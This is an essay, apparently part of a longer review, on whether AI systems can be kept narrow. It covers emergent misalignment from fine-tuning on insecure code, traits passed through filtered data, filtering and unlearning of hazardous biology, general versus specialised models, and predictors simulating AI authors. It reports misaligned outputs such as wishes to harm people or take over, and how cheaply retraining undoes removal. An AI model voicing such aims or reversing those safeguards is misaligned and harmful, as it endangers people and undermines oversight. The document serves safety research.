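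A system can learn autonomously without being broad. AlphaGo Zero taught itself, but only about Go, where the rules determine the winner. A language model can be broad yet learn almost everything from text that people wrote. Byrnes attributes the risk to systems that are both broad and able to extend their own knowledge indefinitely. If he is right, a broad system that stops learning when its training ends might offer much of the protection of a narrow one, although a scaffold that gives the model a memory could weaken that limit.

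A different reply accepts that training gives AI systems strange motives but denies that this must be fatal. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a tangle of inhuman drives will lead to catastrophe once systems become powerful or meet unfamiliar inputs. He thinks such drives would be a serious problem in an AI that pursued long-term outcomes as hard as it could, because even a small flaw in its goals could matter enormously. But he argues that developers can instead aim for systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to go rogue, even if they represent those opportunities in alien ways. He compares these systems to image classifiers, which make errors no person would make but are still reliable enough for many uses outside their training data.

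Carlsmith doesn't consider the matter settled. An AI with some long-term aims might find a harmful plan that its ethical constraints don't rule out, and developers would have to get the generalization right on the first attempt that mattered. He shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm at having to rely on smarter-than-human systems of this kind. His solution is to remove long-term goals as far as possible, which leaves generality untouched and is closer to a cap on agency.

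### Narrow training and broad misalignment

A company that wants a specialist might train a general model further on specialized work. Jan Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that this can change the model's behaviour far outside the speciality. They trained GPT-4o and other models on examples in which an assistant supplies code with security flaws, then asked them questions unrelated to programming. GPT-4o sometimes expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world, though the training examples mentioned neither.

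The flawed code did not cause misalignment by itself. In the controls summarized in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. The rate of misaligned answers also depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues measured 20% misaligned answers on eight questions chosen for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

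Schreiber and Goldstein then ran a much larger test, on GPT-4o and 12 models with downloadable weights, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, and gave both 240 unfinished sentences to complete. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Because any further training can erode alignment a little, a model counted as emergently misaligned only if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. For example, the secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship", while the insecure version described confronting the person with a gun.

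GPT-4o showed the effect again, but of the other 12 models, only two showed it in both training runs and three in one of two. The two models that showed it in both runs were very large, and size accounted for about 45% of the variation between models. The misalignment also tended to appear late in training. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during training, and in five of the seven affected runs they found an earlier copy that had learned at least 90% of the coding task without becoming measurably misaligned. In these runs, developers could have seen the threshold if they were testing for misalignment during training.

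Misalignment was harder to avoid with reckless medical advice. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it became misaligned, and no copy saved earlier in training avoided this while keeping 90% of the task performance. But the test sentences were about harm and safety, which is close to what the advice had taught, so part of this result is to be expected from the training.

Other replications also found the effect but disagree about how regular it is. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models on thirteen sets of training data and found no clear relationship between misalignment and model size. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to erase the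 misalignment almost at once, but largely because their answers differed in length from the bad ones. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the rapid improvement disappeared, and models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

Remedies may also hide the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three practical countermeasures made misaligned answers less common, but the answers still reappeared in particular contexts, including after harmless prompts. A company could therefore test its specialist model thoroughly and still miss the contexts in which it gives misaligned answers.

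All of these experiments applied narrow training to a general model. A network trained only on code would have no concept of betrayal or revenge, and could not have completed the sentence about the friend in either way. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This fits the view that the training acts on something the model already contains. The experiments are therefore a reason to distrust specialized products made from general models, but not a reason to expect that training a protein predictor on incorrect structures would cause anything worse than incorrect predictions.

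The experiments also do not demonstrate a sharp left turn. Soares predicts that capabilities will advance rapidly while alignment fails to keep up. In these experiments, alignment deteriorated while capabilities stayed roughly the same or declined. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports less coherent answers from every model and some loss of capability in several. The experiments and his argument both involve a gap in feedback. Training on examples of code teaches a model what to do with code, and its developers find out afterwards what it has inferred about everything else.

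Inspecting the narrow data may not be enough to prevent this. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and had it generate number sequences. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911, but training a second model on the rest could make it misaligned too.

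## Do systems trained for narrow work stay narrow?

Limiting what a system knows protects people only as long as the system stays ignorant, and some critics doubt that it would for long. They worry that training for one job tends to produce skills for others, as in Yudkowsky's example that a system able to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Language models have developed abilities nobody planned, but they learned from text about almost everything, so they are poor evidence about a system that learns from only one kind of data. Whether such a system stays narrow depends largely on how much of the world its job involves.

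### Closed and open domains

A domain is closed if a fixed kind of input contains nearly all the information needed to tell a good answer from a bad one. In chess, the board and the rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. A protein's sequence of amino acids largely determines its shape, and today's pressure, temperature, wind and humidity largely determine tomorrow's weather. A system can become superhuman at playing chess, predicting protein shapes or forecasting weather without data about anything else.

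Software, law and laboratory management are open domains. A programmer who builds a booking page for a clinic has to expect patients to mistype their birthdays and receptionists to sometimes need to double-book. A lawyer can't judge whether a builder took reasonable care without knowing how builders work and how judges think. A laboratory manager has to notice that a technician has mislabelled a tray, and decide whether a surprising result deserves another week of work. Knowing about people helps with all of these tasks, so training a system to do them well will tend to teach it about people where the data make this possible.

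Many jobs mix closed tasks, such as predicting whether a compound will dissolve, with open ones, such as choosing which compound the laboratory should make next. A developer of narrow systems would leave that choice to people.

Even within a closed domain, skill in one area doesn't fully carry over to another. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. They removed all viral proteins from the training data of some models and tested how well each model ranked the effects of mutations. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models' average correlation with laboratory measurements on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The filtered models' rose by 0.071, about 36% as much (plausible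 range 13% to 60%). On other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

So some skill with viral proteins came from training on the proteins of other organisms, but probably less than half. The loss was uneven, and at the largest model size the researchers could be confident of it in only one viral family, the retroviruses. If a model has trouble generalizing from animal proteins to viral ones, there is little reason to expect it to generalize from proteins to computer hacking, which is absent from its training data.

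### What a versatile agent has to know

Agents that pursue many different goals have a stronger reason to acquire broad knowledge. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Anyone who can set the agent enough goals can reconstruct this model from its choices.

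Suppose a robot arm picks up slippery vials, succeeds seven times in ten, and must choose between two goals: press a green button and then succeed at most *k* times in ten tries, or press a red button and then succeed more than *k* times. A competent agent will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. It will press red when *k* is 6, because more than six successes is the likelier outcome (a probability of 0.65), and green when *k* is 7, because at most seven is likelier (0.62). The value of *k* at which it switches shows that its model puts the success rate at about seven in ten. Repeating the test for every other situation and action would recover the rest of the model. An agent whose model didn't include the odds would often press the wrong button and fail.

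Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, restates the conditions of the theorem. The environment has a finite number of states, it is possible to get from any state to any other, and the probabilities don't change over time. The agent sees the state it is in and does not choose at random. For every goal of up to *n* steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance. If an action leads from one state to another with probability *P*, the estimate of *P* is then wrong by at most:

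√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

For an arm that does at least 90% as well as possible, ten tries (a goal of 21 steps) would give the probability to within 0.15, and a hundred tries (201 steps) would give it to within 0.05. Agents that succeed at longer goals must therefore have more accurate models.

Cifuentes also relaxes several of the conditions. A similar result holds for agents that choose at random or can't see the whole state, provided they do more than half as well as possible. The agent also needn't master every goal of a given length, only those that offer just two alternatives, although their number still grows exponentially with length.

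The theorem does not apply to an agent with one goal or a few short ones. When *n* is 1, the formula divides by zero, so it places no limit on the error. An arm that only moves vials from one rack to another can follow a fixed routine without any estimate of how often its grip fails, as long as no other routine works better. An agent that needs a model may need only a partial one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model has to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose.

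An agent's environment can also be very small. A chess program that could reach any position on request would need an accurate model only of chess. The theorem links the variety of an agent's goals to its knowledge of one environment and does not imply knowledge of any other. It therefore gives little support to the idea that narrow systems become general by themselves.

A system trained for narrow work can pick up broader knowledge, which is more worrying in open domains. For an agent that runs a laboratory, the environment includes the staff. If its developers want it to deal with whatever comes up over several months, it will need to predict what the staff will do, including when they might overrule it. Restricting the agent to a few short goals would remove the need for this knowledge, but an agent built on a language model would have it anyway.

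### Broad training for a narrow skill

Developers may have to train broadly even when they want only one skill. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud et al., 2025) studied how to build systems that are strong but narrow, for both efficiency and safety. In its experiments on an artificial task, networks sometimes needed a wide range of training data to learn a narrow skill within that range.

Broader training data helped when skills depended on one another in a hierarchy. Suppose a network has to read two amounts from an invoice, convert one into another currency and report whether the total exceeds a limit. If it trains only on the final answer, getting better at reading numbers barely improves its results until it can also convert and add them. With broader data, it can practise each skill separately and then combine them. Michaud and colleagues describe this as a curriculum that greatly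 speeds up learning.

A developer could instead train a general model and then delete the parts of the network that a job doesn't need. But Michaud and colleagues found that a skill often isn't confined to parts that can be removed separately. If the same parts help a model read contracts and write persuasive letters, the developer can't delete one skill without damaging the other. The researchers also explored a way of training that moves the wanted skills into parts the developer will keep while the network unlearns other skills.

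An artificial task can't show how many real skills work this way. Protein prediction and chess evidently don't require a general model first. If legal or programming skills do require one, a company would have to build a general system to get its narrow one, then guard or destroy the general one.

### Abilities that rise together

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor, *g*. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the term describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities somebody has. Researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI by treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. If all abilities rise together, a developer might be unable to raise one without raising the rest.

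Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes an index that combines 39 benchmarks into one number, which predicts a model's scores on the separate benchmarks very well. In another analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's score on one mathematics benchmark therefore predicts its programming scores almost as well as it predicts its other mathematics scores.

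Part of this pattern comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates the correlations. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to correct for this using the July 2026 scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and 59.6% after Zhu removed the trend over time. The sample was too small to measure this drop precisely, and it could be anywhere from zero to about 33 percentage points. Earlier studies that Zhu reviews found as many as eight factors, partly because they used different rules for counting them.

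These results are weak evidence about narrow systems, because the studies tested general-purpose models, whose developers typically try to improve nearly everything at once. If a company adds more data on law, chemistry and programming to its next model, all three scores will go up even if no skill helps another. A sample that included AlphaFold would contain a system with superhuman results in one field and no score in most others. To find out whether learning one skill improves others, researchers have to leave one subject out of a model's training and see whether the model learns it anyway.

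### Withholding a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to keep language models from learning things that could help somebody make a biological weapon. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list typical of hazardous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. On questions about such biology that did not show the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

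In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. It scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering made it slightly worse at biology, which is close to medicine, and no worse at other subjects.

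Filtering also became more effective as the models grew, whereas larger models should have caught up if general competence filled in missing subjects. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which help with every subject, while larger models also learn facts specific to each subject, which a filtered model can't get from other text. Together with the protein experiments, this is good evidence against the claim that narrow systems acquire everything else as they improve. All of these models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the trend could change at larger sizes.

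Filtering has to be thorough, because a model can learn from the little that gets through. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from English documents that contained the occasional French phrase. But thorough filters also discard useful material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that one classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

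### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Developers can also let a model learn a subject in a part of the network that they later switch off. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to do this. Training normally adjusts the whole network after each example, but in gradient routing, examples on a chosen subject adjust mainly or only the part set aside for it.

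Shilov and colleagues used a version of this method to confine knowledge of biology to a small fraction of each layer in a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They switched that fraction off after training. The model then had about as much general knowledge as ordinary training with 5% less computation would have given it. Restoring its knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, as much as after strict filtering.

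Confinement works better than filtering when developers can't label all their data, because once part of a network specialises in biology, unlabelled biology documents tend to adjust that part too. Roland and colleagues tested both methods on a model with 800 million parameters, labelling only half the training data. On the subjects they tried to remove, the filtered model did as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. The confined model did as well as one that had completed 60%, so it still kept a lot of the knowledge. Confinement also allows developers to produce several versions of a model from one training run. A company could switch virology on for a vaccine laboratory and off for everybody else.

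### How cheaply retraining restores what is missing

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge a model already has, and they can look very effective until somebody retrains the model. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared several ways to remove medical knowledge from a model with about a billion parameters. Its own method filtered the data, then interrupted training every 50 steps for one step designed to make the model worse at medical text.

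The first three columns of numbers show the change in loss compared with an unfiltered model, where loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The last column shows how much medical text it took to bring each model's predictions of medical papers back to the unfiltered model's level.

| Method | General text | Biology questions | Medical questions | Tokens to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | −0.02 | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
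| Filtering tokens | +0.06 | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | +0.06 | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | +0.01 | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Unlearning did the most damage to the model's medical answers, but retraining undid the unlearning almost as quickly as it undid filtering alone. Suppression during training was about 20 times as hard to undo as filtering and had almost no effect on general text. Even so, two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text in the model's original training.

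*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) offers a partial explanation of why unlearning is weak. In its experiments, knowledge stayed lost if removing it hadn't disturbed the model's other abilities. Once unlearning had made those abilities even 0.1% worse, retraining could easily reverse any further removal. Shilov and colleagues also found unlearning fragile. After unlearning, retraining on 13 million tokens restored their Wikipedia model's knowledge of biology, a seventh of the number needed after confinement.

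The amounts vary enormously between studies, which used different models, subjects and tests of recovery, so only comparisons within a study are informative. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, and the models resisted far longer than models with other safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering would still cost less than $100. Restoring the lost skill in their own largest protein model took at most about $80 of computing time. These estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data, which may be harder to get than the computing time.

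It is also unclear how much of the resistance comes from missing knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that rewriting some of a model's internal numbers, without changing its outputs, could alter which of the *Deep Ignorance* models recovered faster, so a slow recovery does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

Cheap retraining matters most for models that anyone can download and modify. If a company keeps its model private, outsiders can't retrain it unless they steal it. A hedge against misalignment depends more on whether a system could regain the knowledge by itself. A system that stops learning after training couldn't retrain itself, but it might not need to, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions well when the prompt included a relevant passage. An agent with a search engine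 could find such passages, so filtering a subject out of its training would protect people much less if the subject is easy to look up.

The filtered models could do this because they had lost facts but could still read and reason. Bengio and colleagues observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Some dangerous abilities are also hard to separate from useful ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of attacking and defending computer systems, and leaves open whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data. Developers could probably build a legal assistant that knows very little virology. But the experiments here only removed subjects such as medicine and biology. They did not remove the ability to plan or to understand people,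 and an assistant without those abilities would probably be bad at law.

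## Do general models outperform specialised ones?

A law firm would soon replace an assistant that couldn't plan or understand people, and many critics of caps expect the same to happen in most fields. They think developers will move towards general models because of their scientific and economic value, much as Gwern thinks competition pushes developers towards agents. If they are right, a cap on generality would sacrifice much of that value in almost every field. The evidence varies a lot by field.

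### Mathematics and programming contests

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary-school students six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on that year's problems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Their conditions were easier than the students', because people first translated the problems into formal language and the systems had up to three days for some solutions.

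A year later, OpenAI and Google each tested a general reasoning model on the 2025 problems. Both models solved five of the six and scored 35 points, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the students' time limit. OpenAI credited general-purpose training methods for its result. Google used a version of Gemini, a general model, but had given it extra practice on mathematical proofs and some general hints about olympiad problems.

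The general models scored seven more points, but it is more impressive that nobody had to prepare the problems for them. The comparison doesn't show that specialised systems had reached their limit, because the general models were a year newer and faced different problems. Aristotle, which the company Harmonic built to write formal proofs, also solved five of the 2025 problems.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a closer comparison, in programming. To build o1-ioi, a system for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI trained o1, a general reasoning model, further on programming. It also designed a procedure for the contest that split problems into subtasks, generated many candidate programs and chose which ones to submit. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without a procedure designed for the contest.

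| System | Submissions allowed per problem | Score out of 600 | Gold medal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50, as in the contest | 213 | No |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | 362 | Yes |
| o3 | 50 | 396 | Yes |

The newer model, o3, had learned in training to do part of what the researchers had designed by hand. For example, it would write a slow but simple program and use it to check a fast program's answers. On the contest site Codeforces, o3's rating was 2,724, compared with 2,214 for o1-ioi with its full procedure.

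This is good evidence that hand-built specialisation can lose its value within months, but weaker evidence that generality made the difference, because o3 was also a later model with much more training. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have had to tune o3 for the contest as well and see whether its score rose. The distinction may not matter to a company deciding where to spend money, since it has little reason to build a specialist this year if next year's general model will beat it anyway.

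### Who proved the theorems of 2026?

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI (2026) said the proof came from a new general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. Companies revealed less about the models behind the larger results of that autumn.

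One of these results concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, which settled one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *OpenAI says it cracked one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the system at one point had 10,000 sub-agents working on different parts and variations of the problem. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had launched the same internal model on all the open prize problems and a few others. The agents found the proof in about 88 hours.

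Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had meanwhile reached a similar solution to part of the problem. They used two general products, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Buckmaster said progress was slow for most of a year, then rapid from mid-August with the models' help.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 377 more results. The most important was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits an "internal frontier model" and says the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium chatbot service. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to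 a single agent. The selection in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) covers algorithms, combinatorics, logic, quantum computing and probability, so the model was not a specialist in one branch of mathematics.

In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that he had the two of them combine ideas from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Four days later, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of many-dimensional shapes, and a proof of the sunflower conjecture, which concerns collections of sets. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls running open online collaborations on both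 problems years earlier.

General-purpose models very probably produced most of these results. Claude and Codex are general, and in August OpenAI solved ten open problems with Astra, a model it was about to sell to the public. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes the policy writer Dean W. Ball as saying that everyone would soon be able to use the same model for any problem in their lives. It is less certain that the internal model OpenAI used in the autumn was general, because the company's October announcement does not describe how it was trained.

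But a general-purpose model can still have been trained very heavily on mathematics, which developers favour because a computer can mark the answers. The results therefore show that one model can excel at mathematics and also do other work, which was in doubt a few years ago, but they don't show that its other skills helped with the mathematics.

Breadth within mathematics clearly did help. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture applied algebraic number theory, the study of certain extensions of the ordinary number system, to an elementary question about points in a plane. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), one number theorist called the October proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". A system limited to plane geometry would probably have missed the connection behind the disproof, but one that covered all of mathematics and nothing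 about contracts, viruses or human motives might have found both that connection and the October synthesis. Nobody has spent comparable sums on building such a system, so it is not known how much a cap on generality would reduce mathematical ability. The cap would also have to allow for English, the language of most of the mathematical writing the system would need to read.

### Proteins and hurricanes

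AlphaFold is the best-known success of a specialised system. In a 2020 blind test of structure prediction, its second version typically placed a protein's backbone atoms to within about one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), while the next best method was off by nearly three. The other entrants were also specialised, so the test doesn't show how specialised systems compare with general models.

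OpenAI's protein experiment of November 2026 comes closer to comparing general and specialised models. Its general GPT-6 models used reasoning and code to design new proteins to bind chosen targets, a task biologists usually give to specialised models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding across five targets, and about 11% of the designs bound.

A general model led this work, but specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. OpenAI found specialised models worth using even though it had one of the strongest general models in the world. The 11% is hard to judge by itself, because success depends heavily on the target. AlphaProteo, a specialised protein designer that Google DeepMind announced in 2024, had success rates from 9% to 88% on the targets where it worked at all. A fair test would give both kinds of system the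 same targets and number of attempts.

Some builders of specialised systems are also interested in this combination. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced in June 2026 that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that he had become intrigued by large language models as tools for science.

Hurricane forecasting has a clearer public record, because every forecast can be checked against what the storm did. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) ranks Google DeepMind's specialised model first for predicting storm tracks in the 2025 Atlantic season and the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center second. The model did even better in 2026. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), its track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and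 central Pacific through 6 September beat the official ones by up to 30% five days ahead.

The model leads in just part of a forecaster's job. It predicted storm strength only as well as the official forecasts did, and a method that blends several models and corrects their biases did best. The model's forecasts were also less steady. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii, the model had the smallest track errors, but its forecasts swung back and forth while the official track moved steadily east. The Center's forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy for steadiness, because officials deciding on evacuations find it hard to act on a forecast that changes every six hours.

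These rivals were human forecasters, physics-based simulations and blends of models, so the results don't include a comparison with a general language model. They do show that a system can lead the world at a valuable task without any of a language model's breadth. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the model learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of nearly 5,000 storms.

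Breadth within meteorology helped here too. Forecasters used to need coarse global models to predict a storm's track and detailed local ones to predict its strength. WeatherNext predicts both with a single model, and on average its three-day forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The most successful systems in mathematics and weather are therefore both broad within their subject, but only the mathematical ones also have extensive knowledge of other subjects.

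### When one general model is cheaper

A company may choose a general model even where a specialist would do slightly better, because it can spread the cost of one model over many uses. Suppose a general model costs 1,000 units to build and 1 unit to adapt to each task, while a specialist costs 20 units per task. The general model becomes cheaper at 53 tasks, when it costs 1,053 units and the specialists cost 1,060.

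The crossing point moves a long way if the assumptions change. In the table, *n* is the number of tasks.

| Assumption | General model | Specialists | General model is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,000 + *n* | 20*n* | 53 tasks |
| Specialists share data and code, which halves their cost | 1,000 + *n* | 10*n* | 112 tasks |
| Safety rules or liability add 1,000 units to the general model | 2,000 + *n* | 20*n* | 106 tasks |
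| Running the general model costs 20 units more per task | 1,000 + 21*n* | 20*n* | Never |
| Somebody else has already paid to build the general model | *n* | 20*n* | The first task |

The last row describes most customers. A clinic that wants help with its letters rents a language model that other customers are also paying for, which is much cheaper than commissioning a letter-writing system. Microsoft similarly built its diagnostic panel on top of existing general models. Buyers of AI therefore have a stronger incentive to choose general models than the few companies that must come up with the first 1,000 units, although those companies build general models because they expect so many buyers.

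Specialised models have an advantage in running costs when a task is repeated constantly. WeatherNext can produce a 15-day forecast in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, and it now predicts 1,000 possible scenarios for each cyclone. Kahn cites estimates of between $2 million and $22.5 million for the computing behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort. That expense may be acceptable for a theorem, which needs proving only once, but a weather service needs new forecasts several times a day.

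The example also assumes that both options do the task equally well and that somebody can list the tasks in advance. An extra day's warning of a hurricane is worth far more than the cost of building a separate model, so quality can easily outweigh the savings. The second assumption often fails, which favours general models. Much office work consists of small jobs that come up once, such as reconciling two differently formatted lists of suppliers, and nobody will commission a specialised model for those. This is probably the strongest economic argument for generality, and it would still hold if specialised models became cheaper to build.

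A government that wanted to cap generality could still change the prices. The strict liability Aguirre proposes would have an effect like the one in the third row of the table, where an extra 1,000 units doubles the number of tasks a general model needs to pay for itself. Liability would do much less to deter a company that expects thousands of uses for its model.

### Tasks that a computer can check

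In mathematics and competitive programming, a proof checker or a set of tests can check whether a model has succeeded, so the model can train on an enormous number of problems without waiting for a person's judgement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change.

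If they are right, success in mathematics is a poor guide to how well the same model will run a charity or choose a research programme. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding plan can't be checked the way a proof can. The couple may not know what they want until they see it, and the seating may offend relatives.

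The gap is visible even within mathematics, where it takes people to judge whether a computer-verified proof is illuminating. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid. Williams reports that the proof was too long and rough to say yet whether it contained ideas that would help elsewhere. Kahn recounts that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had complained in September that AI was increasingly producing answers without much insight.

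The gap may not last. General agents have improved quickly on freelance projects that people judge, so they are getting better at open-ended work too. Checkable tasks may also matter more than their number suggests. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he says includes making AI better at building AI. Progress at building AI could help with everything else.

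The distinction also weakens the argument that general models' success in mathematics shows the value of generality. Aguirre thinks developers can train a narrow system to beat people at nearly any task they can score, which includes checkable tasks like those in mathematics. General models have had their greatest successes in fields with such tasks, but a determined developer also has the best chance of building a specialist to match them there. Open-ended work gives a specialist much less to train on, so a company that wants help with it will usually turn to a general model, even a mediocre one, because no specialist is available.

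## Can goal-directed agents appear inside predictive models and oracles?

A company that needs a general model could use one that only predicts text or answers questions, rather than an agent, and leave decisions to its staff. This protects people only if the model has no aims of its own, and some researchers think it could develop aims that nobody gave it. The model might reproduce the behaviour of an agent it is predicting, training might produce an agent inside the network, or rewarding accuracy might favour self-fulfilling forecasts. There is also a stranger argument that beings in hypothetical universes could manipulate a near-perfect predictor.

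Scientist AI relies heavily on distinguishing "somebody wrote this" from "this is true". This distinction helps a great deal with imitated agents but much less with the other problems.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

A language model trained only to predict text does not itself pursue its characters' goals. It can continue a tyrant's speech or an opponent's reply, and it will write that a villain's plan fails if such stories usually end that way. The goals belong to a simulated agent, which is a character or author whose behaviour the model reproduces. The model's skill limits how capable this agent can be but not what it aims for. A pure predictor could therefore produce a dangerous plan by predicting the text of somebody who would write one.

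*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) tries to work out when goal-directed agents appear inside predictive models. In its account, the model treats a prompt as evidence about the world, infers what kind of world would contain that text, and predicts what comes next in that world. If a user supplies the title of a research paper and some glowing reviews, the model has to infer who would have written the paper.

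Suppose 10% of possible authors are AIs, and 30% of AIs but only 1% of people could write the requested paper. Out of 1,000 possible authors, 30 of the 100 AIs could have written it, and so could 9 of the 900 people. The model should therefore treat the author as an AI with a probability of 30/39, or about 77%. More ambitious requests raise the figure:

| Requested text | AIs that could write it | People who could write it | Probability that the author is an AI |
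|---|---|---|---|
| A routine news report | 80% | 80% | 10% |
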